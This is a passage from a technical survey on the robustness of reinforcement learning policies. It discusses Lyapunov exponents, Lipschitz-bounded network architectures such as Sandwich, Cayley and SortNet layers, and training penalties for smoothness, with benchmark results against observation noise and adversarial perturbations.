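The recursion gives the worst growth that the constants allow. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ1, describes the growth that actually occurs, including the effect of feedback that pulls trajectories together. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d_t ≈ d₀ · e^(λ1 t),

as long as it remains small. A positive λ1 means that the trajectories separate exponentially, and a negative one means that they converge. The time for the distance to double is ln 2/λ1, or about 0.69/λ1 steps. An exponent of 0.1 corresponds to doubling about every 7 steps.

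The distance between two trajectories can't grow forever in a robot with limited joint angles and speeds. A system is called chaotic when nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. After enough time, the two trajectories are about as different as if they had started from unrelated states.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ1 in seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Three are simple: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. In three others, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and in the last, a cheetah-like robot has to run. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict the results of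 its actions.

They started from 20 initial states and followed small displacements of size 0.0001, one for each dimension of the state. Every 10 steps, they rescaled the displacements to keep them small and made them perpendicular again to stop them from all turning towards the direction of fastest growth. The average growth over 1,000 steps gave the exponents.

λ1 was 0 in every task when the controller took no action. In the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 policies brought nearby trajectories together, giving negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 produced small positive ones. In the walker and cheetah tasks, λ1 was positive under all three algorithms.

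Young and Pugeault also calculated exponents for the sequence of rewards. These were negative in the simple tasks and positive in the walker and cheetah tasks. So in the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's trajectories diverged but its rewards did not. In the cart-pole task, the states kept circling within a high-reward region, so the agent scored well whichever trajectory it followed, even though the exact trajectory was unpredictable.

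In one test, a SAC policy controlled a walking robot whose initial torso angle differed by at most 0.0005 degrees between runs. The runs diverged clearly after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards, even though the policy performed well on average.

These displacements changed the true state directly. A false reading that changes one action also displaces the next true state, and the difference can then grow in the same way, even if all later readings are correct.

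Young and Pugeault did not measure the policies' Lipschitz constants, so their results don't show whether steep policies caused the divergence. The recursion implies that λ1 is at most ln(L_s + L_a L), so a positive exponent shows that L_s + L_a L is above 1, which could be due to either the policy or the environment. The environment could be responsible because a walking robot's motion can change sharply with its state when a foot touches the ground slightly earlier or later. The comparison with no control doesn't settle the matter, because a walker without power presumably collapses and lies still, which is very different from walking. Measuring the policy's Jacobian along the same trajectories would help to separate the two causes.

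### Slowing the divergence

Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training to make trajectories diverge less. From each starting state, the learned model predicts three possible futures, which differ because the model and the policy both sample randomly. The penalty is the variance among the three, in both the predicted states and the model's internal variables. It is an indirect way of reducing λ1, because it measures the spread caused by random sampling rather than the growth of a small displacement.

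| Task | λ1, ordinary | λ1, with penalty | Doubling time, ordinary | Doubling time, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 21 steps | Differences shrink |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 28 steps | 30 steps |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 47 steps | 29 steps |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 4.1 steps | 10.6 steps |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 4.3 steps | 4.9 steps |
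| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 5.2 steps | 6.3 steps |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 21 steps | 24 steps |

The exponent fell in six tasks and rose in Cartpole Swingup. It became negative only in Pointmass. The reward without noise stayed similar in most tasks, although it fell from 738 to 675 in Cheetah Run and rose from 781 to 866 in Cartpole Swingup.

Walker Stand had the largest improvement, but its trajectories still diverged early in the episode. At the ordinary rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 55 steps. With the penalty, this takes about 141 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

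Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The penalty improved the reward in four of them but made little difference in Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The exponent had fallen most in Walker Stand, and it had risen in Cartpole Swingup, where the reward improved. The penalty seems to help against noise, but a lower λ1 doesn't explain well which tasks benefit. With only three trained policies per task, some of the differences in λ1 may be due to chance.

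### Returns that change at every scale

A positive λ1 doesn't necessarily make the total reward, or return, highly sensitive to the initial state, because discounting works against it. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, calculated where the balance lies. A small difference in state grows like e^(λ1 t), while the discount shrinks like γᵗ. The sum of their products is finite if

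λ1 < −ln γ.

Below this threshold, the return is a Lipschitz function near the initial state, provided that the policy is deterministic and that the environment, rewards and policy are all locally Lipschitz. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01, which corresponds to a doubling time of 69 steps. All the positive exponents in the table above exceed it.

Above the threshold, Wang and colleagues can prove only a weaker property called Hölder continuity. An initial difference δ then changes the return by at most a constant times δ^p, where

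p = −ln γ / λ1.

When p = 1, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. When p is close to 0, making δ smaller hardly lowers the limit. The ordinary Dreamer V3 policy in Walker Stand has p ≈ 0.06, so a sensor a thousand times more precise would reduce the limit by only about a third. With Young and Pugeault's penalty, p is about 0.15, and the same sensor would reduce it by about two thirds.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the policy's steepness alone determines whether the total cost is a Lipschitz function of the initial state. The state lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is the action, clipped to that range. The policy is a = θs with θ positive, so its Lipschitz constant is θ and λ1 = ln θ. The cost of each step is |s|. The total cost is Lipschitz if θ is below 1/γ, or about 1.01. If θ = 2, an agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there at zero cost, but from any other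 starting point the state doubles at each step until it reaches −1 or 1.

| Initial state | Steps to reach the edge | Total discounted cost, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | About 68 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | About 83 |

An initial difference of one trillionth leads to a loss of 68 out of a possible 100. In this case, the limit set by p cannot be any tighter.

Young and Pugeault summarise the theorem by saying that the return is Lipschitz only if λ1 is below the threshold. This is a reasonable warning, but Wang and colleagues point out an exception. If every state and action earns the same reward, the return stays constant however chaotic the trajectories are. The return loses its smoothness only if the rewards also differ between the separating trajectories.

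The theorem also assumes that episodes never end. Over a finite number of steps, a smooth environment and policy always give a smooth return, but its slope can be enormous. At Walker Stand's ordinary exponent, the growth formula would allow a Lipschitz constant of around 10⁶⁹ after 1,000 steps. Because the state is bounded, the return can be that steep only over tiny distances. For realistic sensor errors, the return may still behave as if it had no well-defined slope.

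Wang and colleagues prove that, above the same threshold, the return need not be a Lipschitz function of the policy's weights either. A graph of the return against the weights can then be fractal, meaning that it stays rough at every scale. The slope of the return, which policy gradient methods follow to improve a policy during training, may not exist.

Researchers tested whether the return is Lipschitz by changing a network's weights by small random amounts and measuring how the variance of the return depended on the size of the changes. If the return is Lipschitz, making the changes ten times smaller reduces the variance by a factor of about 100 or more. An inverted pendulum passed this test with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43, which means that the variance fell by a factor of only about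 7. They also found rough returns for a one-legged hopping robot, and the graphs for both robots became rougher as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. The networks had randomly chosen weights, so the results show how rough the return may be at the start of training. The return could be smoother or rougher for trained policies.

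## Does building a bound into the network make a policy more robust?

Every upper bound on lost reward gets looser as the policy's Lipschitz constant L grows, and ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. An alternative is to build the network from parts that can't stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a chosen factor, whatever their weights, so L stays bounded during and after training. Whether the policy can still learn its task depends heavily on the choice of parts.

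### Linear layers with a norm of at most 1

If every linear layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and every activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, multiplying these bounds gives a bound of 1 for the whole network. Multiplying the output by 10 raises the bound to 10. Barbara and colleagues tested three ways of building such layers, all of which give a certified upper bound in the ℓ2 norm.

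Spectral normalisation divides a learned matrix A by its largest singular value. For example, A = diag(3, 1) becomes diag(1, 1/3). The direction that A stretched most is now unchanged, but the other shrinks to a third. If the next layer is diag(1, 3), normalisation turns it into diag(1/3, 1), and the two layers together multiply both coordinates by 1/3. Their true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/3, although the certified bound is still 1. With ten such pairs, the true constant is about 1/59,000, so the network's output almost stops responding to its input, even though the designer intended a constant of 1. Implementations usually estimate the singular value with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so a layer's norm can slightly exceed 1 until the estimate converges.

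An almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer rescales each column of A separately. It multiplies column i by

1 / √(Σⱼ |AᵀA|ᵢⱼ).

Each entry of AᵀA is the dot product of two columns, so a column shrinks more if it is long or overlaps with the others. For diag(3, 1), the factors are 1/3 and 1, and the rescaled layer is the identity matrix, which doesn't shrink any input. When the columns overlap, the rescaled layer still shrinks inputs in some directions.

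The norm of AD never exceeds 1, where D is the diagonal matrix of the factors. Each diagonal entry of D⁻² − AᵀA equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix M with this property satisfies yᵀMy ≥ 0 for every y, so ‖Ay‖² ≤ ‖D⁻¹y‖². Setting y = Dx gives ‖ADx‖ ≤ ‖x‖.

A Cayley layer is exactly orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. It starts from any square matrix P, forms A = P − Pᵀ, and uses the weights

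W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

In two dimensions, if the top right entry of P is t and the others are zero, W rotates the plane by an angle of 2 arctan t. With t = 1, this is a quarter turn. W is a rotation whatever value training gives t.

### What these layers cannot represent

Preserving lengths in the linear layers doesn't guarantee that a network can represent every function within its Lipschitz bound. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights of its two layers, (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1), each have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both by √2 to bring each norm down to 1 gives |x|/2, which is half as steep as the bound allows.

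*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018) reports that ReLU networks with limited norms can't approximate even very simple Lipschitz functions, because they have to give up steepness to gain nonlinearity. Replacing ReLU with an activation that sorts groups of hidden values gave better results in all of the paper's experiments, none of which involved reinforcement learning.

The Sandwich layer keeps ordinary activations but places each one between two matrices that it constrains jointly:

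g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. With Ψ = I, A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, a single ReLU Sandwich layer equals |x| exactly. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, but the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The proof uses the same inequality as LipSDP. Let two inputs differ by Δx, let Δh be the resulting difference in the activations' outputs, and write u = ΨΔh. Each activation's output moves in the same direction as its input and no further, which gives ‖u‖² ≤ √2 uᵀBΔx. The layer's output changes by √2Aᵀu, and

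‖√2Aᵀu‖² = 2‖u‖² − 2‖Bᵀu‖²

≤ 2√2 uᵀBΔx − 2‖Bᵀu‖²

= ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δx − √2Bᵀu‖².

The last line is at most ‖Δx‖², so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. LipSDP bounds a finished network by solving an optimisation problem, whereas Sandwich layers satisfy the condition for any parameters. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by √10 gives a certified bound of 10.

### A pendulum that tolerates delays and attacks

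Barbara and colleagues first compared Sandwich policies with ordinary networks on the pendulum. They gave both types about the same number of parameters and tuned the training settings only for the ordinary network, which if anything favoured it. For each setting, they trained ten policies from different random seeds and tested them from 1,024 random starting states.

The task penalises distance from upright, speed and effort, so a reward closer to zero is better. The unconstrained policy scored −153 and a Sandwich policy with a bound of 4 scored −157. The bound lowered the reward very little when the readings were correct, even though the best policy for this task has sharp switches.

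They then delayed the readings by 0.1 seconds. The unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but the Sandwich policy could. The delay makes the readings inaccurate. If the pendulum is turning at 1 radian per second, a reading 0.1 seconds old is off by 0.1 radians. The bound limits how much this error can change the policy's action, as it does for any other error in the readings.

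An attack with an ℓ2 size of 0.11 also toppled the pendulum under the unconstrained policy, but under the Sandwich policy it oscillated only slightly. With a Lipschitz bound of 4, this attack can change the output by at most 0.44, compared with a torque range of 2 newton-metres. The test was demanding because the attacker had full access to the simulator and used its gradients to plan perturbations that would reduce the reward.

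Robustness to both disturbances fell steadily as the bound rose. The lowest bound, 3, hurt performance even without disturbances.

### Four designs play Pong

Barbara and colleagues compared all four layer types on Pong. For each type and bound, they trained four networks from different initialisations and played 20 games with each network. They increased the disturbance until the policy's average score, which can range from −21 to 21, fell below zero.

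| Network | Certified bound | Largest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Random noise needed to beat it | ℓ2 attack needed | ℓ∞ attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.21 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
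| AOL | 60 | 15.3 | 1.31 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.52 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |

The Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 did best overall. It gave up about half a point of score but withstood ℓ2 attacks more than ten times larger than those that beat the unconstrained network. The attacks that did beat it made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place and partly hid the puck. Random noise strong enough to beat it would also make the game hard for a person.

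It is less clear how much of this robustness the certificate explains. If the bound of 10 applies to pixel values from 0 to 255, as the attack sizes suggest, an attack of size 200 could move the scores by up to 2,000, and the certificate guarantees nothing useful. If the network first divides each pixel by 255, the same attack could move the scores by at most 7.8. Even then, the certificate could guarantee that the policy keeps its preferred move only if the margin were larger than that.

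Two of the three researchers who ranked the designs, Wang and Manchester, also have a stake in one of them, the Sandwich layer, which they introduced in 2023.

### A smaller constant and a worse policy

Lowering a network's Lipschitz constant does not always make its policy more robust. For the spectrally normalised network with a bound of 60, the search found a sensitivity of 24.7, about one-thirtieth of the unconstrained network's 738. Yet the normalised network barely won its games, and ℓ2 attacks half as large as those needed against the unconstrained network were enough to beat it.

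The way the experiment measures robustness partly explains this result. It counts an attack as successful when the average score drops below zero, and a policy that scores 1.21 without any attack is already close to that threshold. A weak policy can therefore look fragile even if perturbations rarely change its actions.

The networks with a bound of 100 allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The search found almost the same sensitivity for spectral normalisation (42.4) as for Sandwich layers (42.5), but the Sandwich network scored 20.2 instead of 14.8 and withstood ℓ2 attacks twice as large. The Cayley network with the same bound scored slightly more than the unconstrained network and had a sensitivity of 47.0, but a slightly lower level of random noise was enough to beat it. With four networks per setting, this difference in noise tolerance may be due to chance. But a constant sixteen times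 smaller brought no visible gain against noise, although it nearly tripled the size of the ℓ2 attack needed to beat the network. The constant limits the effect of a perturbation in the worst direction, and random noise seldom points in that direction.

A loose bound is one possible reason the networks with spectral normalisation learned so badly. When the certified bound was 5, the largest sensitivity found was only 1.14, so the layers had made the network much flatter than the bound required.

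However, excessive flatness can't fully explain the spectrally normalised networks' low scores. They had measured sensitivities of 6.05 and 24.7 and scored −18.7 and 1.21 at Pong, respectively. The Sandwich network with a bound of 5 was flatter than both, with a sensitivity of 4.16, but scored 17.5.

Barbara and colleagues think the difference comes from expressiveness, the range of functions a design can represent within its bound. Sandwich layers include every linear layer with a norm of at most 1 as a special case, and they can also represent functions like |x| at full steepness. The results for Cayley layers fit this explanation and show that a tight bound isn't enough to give a good policy. With a bound of 10, the Cayley network came closer to its certified limit than the Sandwich network (8.99 against 6.90), but it scored lower and was easier to attack.

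Slow training may also have limited the constrained networks. Those with spectral normalisation and AOL layers learned much more slowly than the unconstrained one, even with large bounds, and all the networks used training settings chosen for ordinary convolutional networks. A design may be able to represent a winning policy but not reach it in the available time. Longer training with settings tuned for each design would help to show whether a network cannot represent a winning policy or has just not learned one yet.

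*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also compares layer types, though its networks are not policies. They compute Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a number that a suitable controller can always reduce, and so help to prove that a system stays within a safe region. The extra expressiveness of Sandwich layers clearly helped on one of two tasks. For an inverted pendulum, the verified region covered 59.5% of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 73.8% with Sandwich layers. For a pole on a cart, all three covered between 5.3% and 5.4%.

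### SortRL limits the change in every pixel

An ℓ2 bound gives weak protection against an attacker who slightly changes every pixel, because such a change has a large ℓ2 norm. The SortRL policies of Nie and colleagues limit sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm instead, using a network design called SortNet that gives them a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Each SortNet unit adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes their absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest. It then adds them up with the fixed weights

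1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and offsets of zero, the inputs 0.3 and −0.8 become 0.8 and 0.3, and the unit outputs 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.475. If no input changes by more than 0.1, neither does the largest absolute value, the second largest, or any other in the sorted list. The weights add up to at most 1, so the output can't change by more than 0.1 either. A stack of such layers has the same property.

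SortNet is hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Its units produce non-negative values at first, and these build up from layer to layer unless the network subtracts their average. The right average depends on the observations, which keep changing as an agent improves. The training method, SortRL, avoids this problem by policy distillation. An ordinary network, the teacher, first learns the task by reinforcement learning. It then plays without any attack to produce a fixed dataset of states and actions, with 50,000 examples for simple control tasks or 100,000 for video games. The SortNet student learns from this dataset.

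The student's loss has two parts. The first rewards choosing the teacher's action. The second widens the student's margin, but only where the student already agrees with the teacher and the margin is below a chosen threshold. Training gradually shifts weight from the first part to the second. Because SortNet's Lipschitz constant is fixed, wider margins give the student a larger guaranteed robust radius.

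Nie and colleagues used DQN agents as teachers and tested the students on four Atari games. The attack took ten steps of projected gradient descent on each frame. Perturbations of size 1/255 and 5/255 change each pixel by at most one and five grey levels, respectively. The last column gives the share of actions proven to stay the same under any perturbation of size 1/255.

| Game | Teacher, no attack | Teacher, 1/255 | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, 5/255 | Best rival, 5/255 | SortRL actions certified |
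|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 31,545 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 1,323.8 | 1,317.8 | 1,182.5 | 99.69% |

The students performed almost as well as their teachers, and an attack that ruined the teachers' performance did the students little harm even when it was five times as large. The best competing policies all came from RADIAL, which trains ordinary networks with a loss based on bounds on their outputs.

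At 1/255, the certificate applies to nearly every action and doesn't depend on the quality of the attack. The scores at 5/255 are weaker evidence, since a better attack might have found perturbations that this one missed. A certificate at 1/255 doesn't guarantee robustness at 5/255. For example, SA-DQN, a rival that trains with a smoothness penalty, also had 100% of its Pong actions certified at 1/255, but it lost by an average of almost 20 points at 5/255. Nie and colleagues partly addressed the concern about missed perturbations by trying stronger attacks. On Freeway at 20/255, SortRL scored 27.2, compared with 21.2 for the best rival.

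On two games with randomly generated levels, Jumper and CoinRun, attacks again made little difference to SortRL. On Jumper's training levels, it scored 9.10 both without an attack and under an attack of size 5/255, while an ordinary agent dropped from 8.69 to 3.42. On new levels, SortRL scored only 4.65, with or without the attack. A bound on the effect of small pixel changes can't help a policy with levels it has never seen, because their images differ by much more than that.

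The students differ from ordinary agents in their architecture, their training by imitation and the loss that widens their margins, so the results support the combination, and the bound may explain only part of the robustness. In some simple control tasks, such as MountainCar and LunarLander, the students earned slightly less reward than their teachers when readings were correct. Nie and colleagues suggest that pressure towards wide margins may have reduced the networks' expressive power.

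### LipsNet rescales its output

For robots, the usual goal is smooth motion. Many developers add a penalty for jerky movement to the reward, but *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) warns that such penalties are hard to tune. The policy may do almost nothing if the penalty is too large, or keep oscillating if it is too small.

LipsNet leaves the reward alone and changes the policy network. Song and colleagues call its central step Multi-dimensional Gradient Normalization. Take an ordinary network f with Jacobian J(x) at observation x. In outline, LipsNet outputs

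π(x) = K(x) · f(x) / ‖J(x)‖,

with a small number added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. K(x) is the desired local constant, and it can vary with the observation, so the policy can react sharply in some situations and gently in others. A single global bound has to allow for the sharpest reaction everywhere.

If f is linear near x and K is constant there, LipsNet's formula gives a local slope of exactly K. But it doesn't give a certified bound between observations where the Jacobian differs. For example, let K = 1 and let f(x) be 1 + x below zero and 1 + 3x above it. LipsNet outputs about 1 just below zero, where the slope of f is 1, and about 1/3 just above zero, where the slope is 3, so its output jumps even though f is continuous. Smooth activations such as tanh prevent jumps, but the slope of the rescaled output then depends on how fast ‖J‖ changes, which the formula doesn't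 limit. LipsNet also has to compute a Jacobian every time it acts.

Song and colleagues nevertheless found that LipsNet produced much smoother actions than an ordinary network and tolerated noise well. In *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots*, a different group tested the approach on a harder task, controlling a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Their policy uses the same normalisation, with a second network choosing a local constant that changed with the robot's surroundings. The policy moved more smoothly than the baselines and followed the commanded speed more accurately. This supports LipsNet as a practical way to reduce action fluctuation, but we can't infer what an attacker could do from smooth walking under ordinary conditions.

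### LipsNet++ adds a filter

Action fluctuation has two ingredients. When a deterministic policy receives a changing observation x, its action changes at the rate

da/dt = J · dx/dt.

The action can therefore jitter because J is large or because the observation fluctuates. In 2025, Song and colleagues treated these causes as separate problems in LipsNet++, a policy network with a filter followed by a controller.

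The filter uses a Fourier transform to split a short history of observations into slow and fast components. It multiplies each component by a learned number, then converts the result back into a sequence of readings. Noise tends to dominate the fast components, while a robot's movement is mostly slow, so the filter can learn to suppress the fast ones. The controller is a network that turns the filtered readings into an action, and a penalty during training keeps its Jacobian small.

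A filter can reduce sensor noise without making the controller less steep. For example, averaging four readings with independent noise halves the typical error. But it doesn't correct for a sensor that always reads 0.02 too high, or an attacker who shifts every reading in the same direction. Filtering out fast changes can also delay the controller's response to a real sudden change.

Like RobustVLA, LipsNet++ penalizes the Jacobian, which doesn't give a certified bound, so it belongs more with the training penalties than with the Sandwich layer. It is more practical than LipsNet because it doesn't need the Jacobian to choose actions and works with most actor-critic algorithms. Song and colleagues report that it had the best noise robustness and smoothness among the methods they compared, in simulation and on real hardware, including a small wheeled vehicle.

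*ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds filtering into each neuron. The neurons follow a simple differential equation and respond slowly to fast changes, with a response time that depends on the state. Wang, Wang and colleagues report smoother actions than LipsNet produces. Several of them also developed LipsNet and LipsNet++, so their comparison is not an independent check of either.

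Work on humanoid robots gives a different reason for limiting the weights. Simulated motors can often change their torque instantly, and policies trained on them may rely on rapid changes that real motors can't follow. Penalising the policy's gradient makes the torque smoother, but training then has to differentiate that gradient, which takes a lot of GPU memory. Spectral normalisation avoids this because it needs only a few multiplications with each weight matrix. This makes it attractive for large-scale simulation, even though its results on Pong were poor. The looseness of the bound may matter less for a small network that takes joint angles as input, but the lower memory use doesn't show that it does.

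### Bounded policies that imitate an expert

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a Lipschitz bound into the policy networks of larger simulated robots in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*. They trained the policies by behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns from recorded examples of an expert's actions, without receiving rewards. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and each dataset contained 100 episodes.

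Their network is also called LipsNet, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' design. It limits each weight matrix by its ∞-norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This is the most the matrix can stretch a vector in the ℓ∞ norm. Each layer rescales its weights so that this norm equals a positive learned number. The product of these numbers is a certified upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

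Training penalizes the network only when the product exceeds the target, so the network can be as steep as the target allows. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the product ends up below the target, but multiplying the learned numbers after training gives the bound that the policy actually satisfies.

Wu and colleagues trained each type of policy four times and tested it with random noise and two kinds of learned attack. The worst result always came from one of the learned attacks.

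| Task and error size | Target bound | Ordinary, no error | Ordinary, worst case | Bounded, no error | Bounded, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 | 889 | 3,330 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D, 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 | 1,394 | 4,370 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 | 2,348 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 10 | 483 | 186 | 473 | 207 |

Without errors, the bound reduced reward by at most about 2%, and it improved the worst case in all four tasks. The gain was largest for Walker2D and Humanoid and small for Hopper and CartPole. Under the worst attack, the Humanoid policy lost about a third of its reward with the bound and more than half without it. Results varied widely between episodes. The standard deviation in the worst case for Walker2D was above 1,500 for both policies, and four training runs are too few to measure the average gain precisely.

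The bounded policies also did better in the worst case than policies trained with a smoothness penalty called SR²L. The penalty hardly improved on ordinary training in any task, and on Hopper and CartPole its worst-case performance was slightly lower.

Wu and colleagues present the bound as a certificate of robustness, and they prove a limit on the lost reward for both random and deterministic policies. For deterministic policies, the limit is

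lost value ≤ [L_r + γR_max L_P / (1 − γ)] · Lε / (1 − γ),

where rewards lie between 0 and R_max, L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state and action, and L_P limits how fast the probabilities of the next state change, measured by total variation distance. Unlike the limit based on Wasserstein distance, this one doesn't require γ times the growth of differences to stay below 1. It needs randomness in the environment instead. If a simulator is deterministic, even a tiny change in torque usually leads to a different next state with certainty. The total variation distance is then 1, however small the change was, and no finite L_P exists. The physics in Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid is deterministic, so the limit gives no guarantee for these tasks.

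The CartPole policy chooses actions at random from its softmax probabilities, and the limit applies, but it is far too weak to help. With a network constant of 10 and errors of 0.1, each score can move by 1, and the sharp softmax limit allows a total variation distance of 0.46. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the corresponding limit on lost value is 0.46 / (1 − γ)², or about 4,600, although the policy can't lose more than 100.

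The certificates reliably limit how far the actions can move. For Hopper, each motor command runs from −1 to 1, and a network that meets its target of 50 can change a command by at most 1.5 after an error of 0.03, which is still three quarters of the range. The improvement in the worst case is therefore an experimental result that is consistent with the proved limits but doesn't follow from them.

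## Can training penalties or averaging over noise make an ordinary network smoother?

A designer can also keep an ordinary network and change how it trains. The usual way is to add a penalty for sensitivity to the training loss:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ · penalty.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between reward and smoothness during training. The trained policy takes no longer to run than one trained without the penalty, which matters on a robot with limited computing power.

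A training penalty acts only on the observations sampled during training, so unlike an architectural bound, it guarantees nothing about the policy's slope elsewhere. Suppose training penalises the slope only at readings x that are multiples of 0.1. The policy a = x − sin(20πx)/(20π) has slope 0 at each of these readings, so its penalty is zero, but its slope is 2 halfway between them.

Averaging the network's output over random noise gives a bound that holds for every input, whatever the weights, but the network has to run many times for each decision.

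### Penalties on differences between actions

CAPS, a 2021 method, uses two penalties, which Kwak and Hwang describe as temporal and spatial. The temporal penalty is the distance between consecutive actions, ‖π(x_{t+1}) − π(x_t)‖. The spatial penalty is ‖π(x̃) − π(x_t)‖, where x̃ is the observation x_t with Gaussian noise added. Only the spatial penalty directly discourages the policy from reacting to false readings.

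The spatial penalty limits average sensitivity, which can be much lower than the Lipschitz constant. If the penalty uses squared distances and the noise has a small spread s, it averages about s² times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. For a policy with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that sum is 100 if the slope is 1 in every direction, and also 100 if the slope is 10 in one direction and 0 in all others. The penalty is the same, but the Lipschitz constant is ten times larger in the second case.

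L2C2, from 2022, adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the robot's motion. It compares the action at x_t with the action at

x̃ = x_t + u · (x_{t+1} − x_t),

where u is a random number between −1 and 1, drawn separately for each input. The policy has to act consistently across the region that it crosses in one step but may react sharply outside it. However, an input that didn't change during the step stays the same in x̃, so the penalty does nothing at that moment to protect against a false reading of that input.

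Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the original version of L2C2, which Kobayashi had designed, and found almost no smoothing. They traced the failure to the implementation and changed three parts of it.

The original gives more weight to comparison points close to x_t and measures closeness by the largest absolute value of u over all inputs. With 100 inputs, this maximum averages 0.99, so nearly every comparison point gets almost the minimum weight. The redesign raises the maximum to a power that grows with the number of inputs. In this example, the power is about 90, which turns 0.99 into 0.40.

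The original also measures the difference between two action distributions by the Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1. For two normal distributions with the same spread σ, the gradient of the squared distance is about 18 times weaker when the means are 6σ apart than when they are 2σ apart. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on training where the policy is steepest. The redesign uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradient keeps growing as the means move apart.

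Finally, the original averages the penalty over a batch of observations, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case. The redesign replaces the average with

T · ln Σ exp(penaltyᵢ / T),

where T is the average penalty in the batch. If four observations have penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one now accounts for 71% of the pressure on the weights, compared with 25% when every observation counts equally.

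Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesign on a double pendulum, a hopping robot and a 15-segment swimmer, each with two training algorithms and 20 random seeds. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the observations. The redesign produced smoother actions in all six cases and more reward in every case except the hopping robot with one of the algorithms. Adding any one of the changes to the original L2C2 helped little, and removing one from the redesign usually made the results clearly worse.

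A real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, followed speed commands about as accurately when trained with the penalty as without it, and used less energy. When the sideways speed was doubled and the pauses between commands were removed, the robot trained without the penalty fell, while the smoother one kept walking. This test measured robustness to sudden commands rather than to false readings.

On a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running fast, stronger smoothing reduced the reward. The right weight therefore still depends on the task.

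### ASAP and the source of its smoothness

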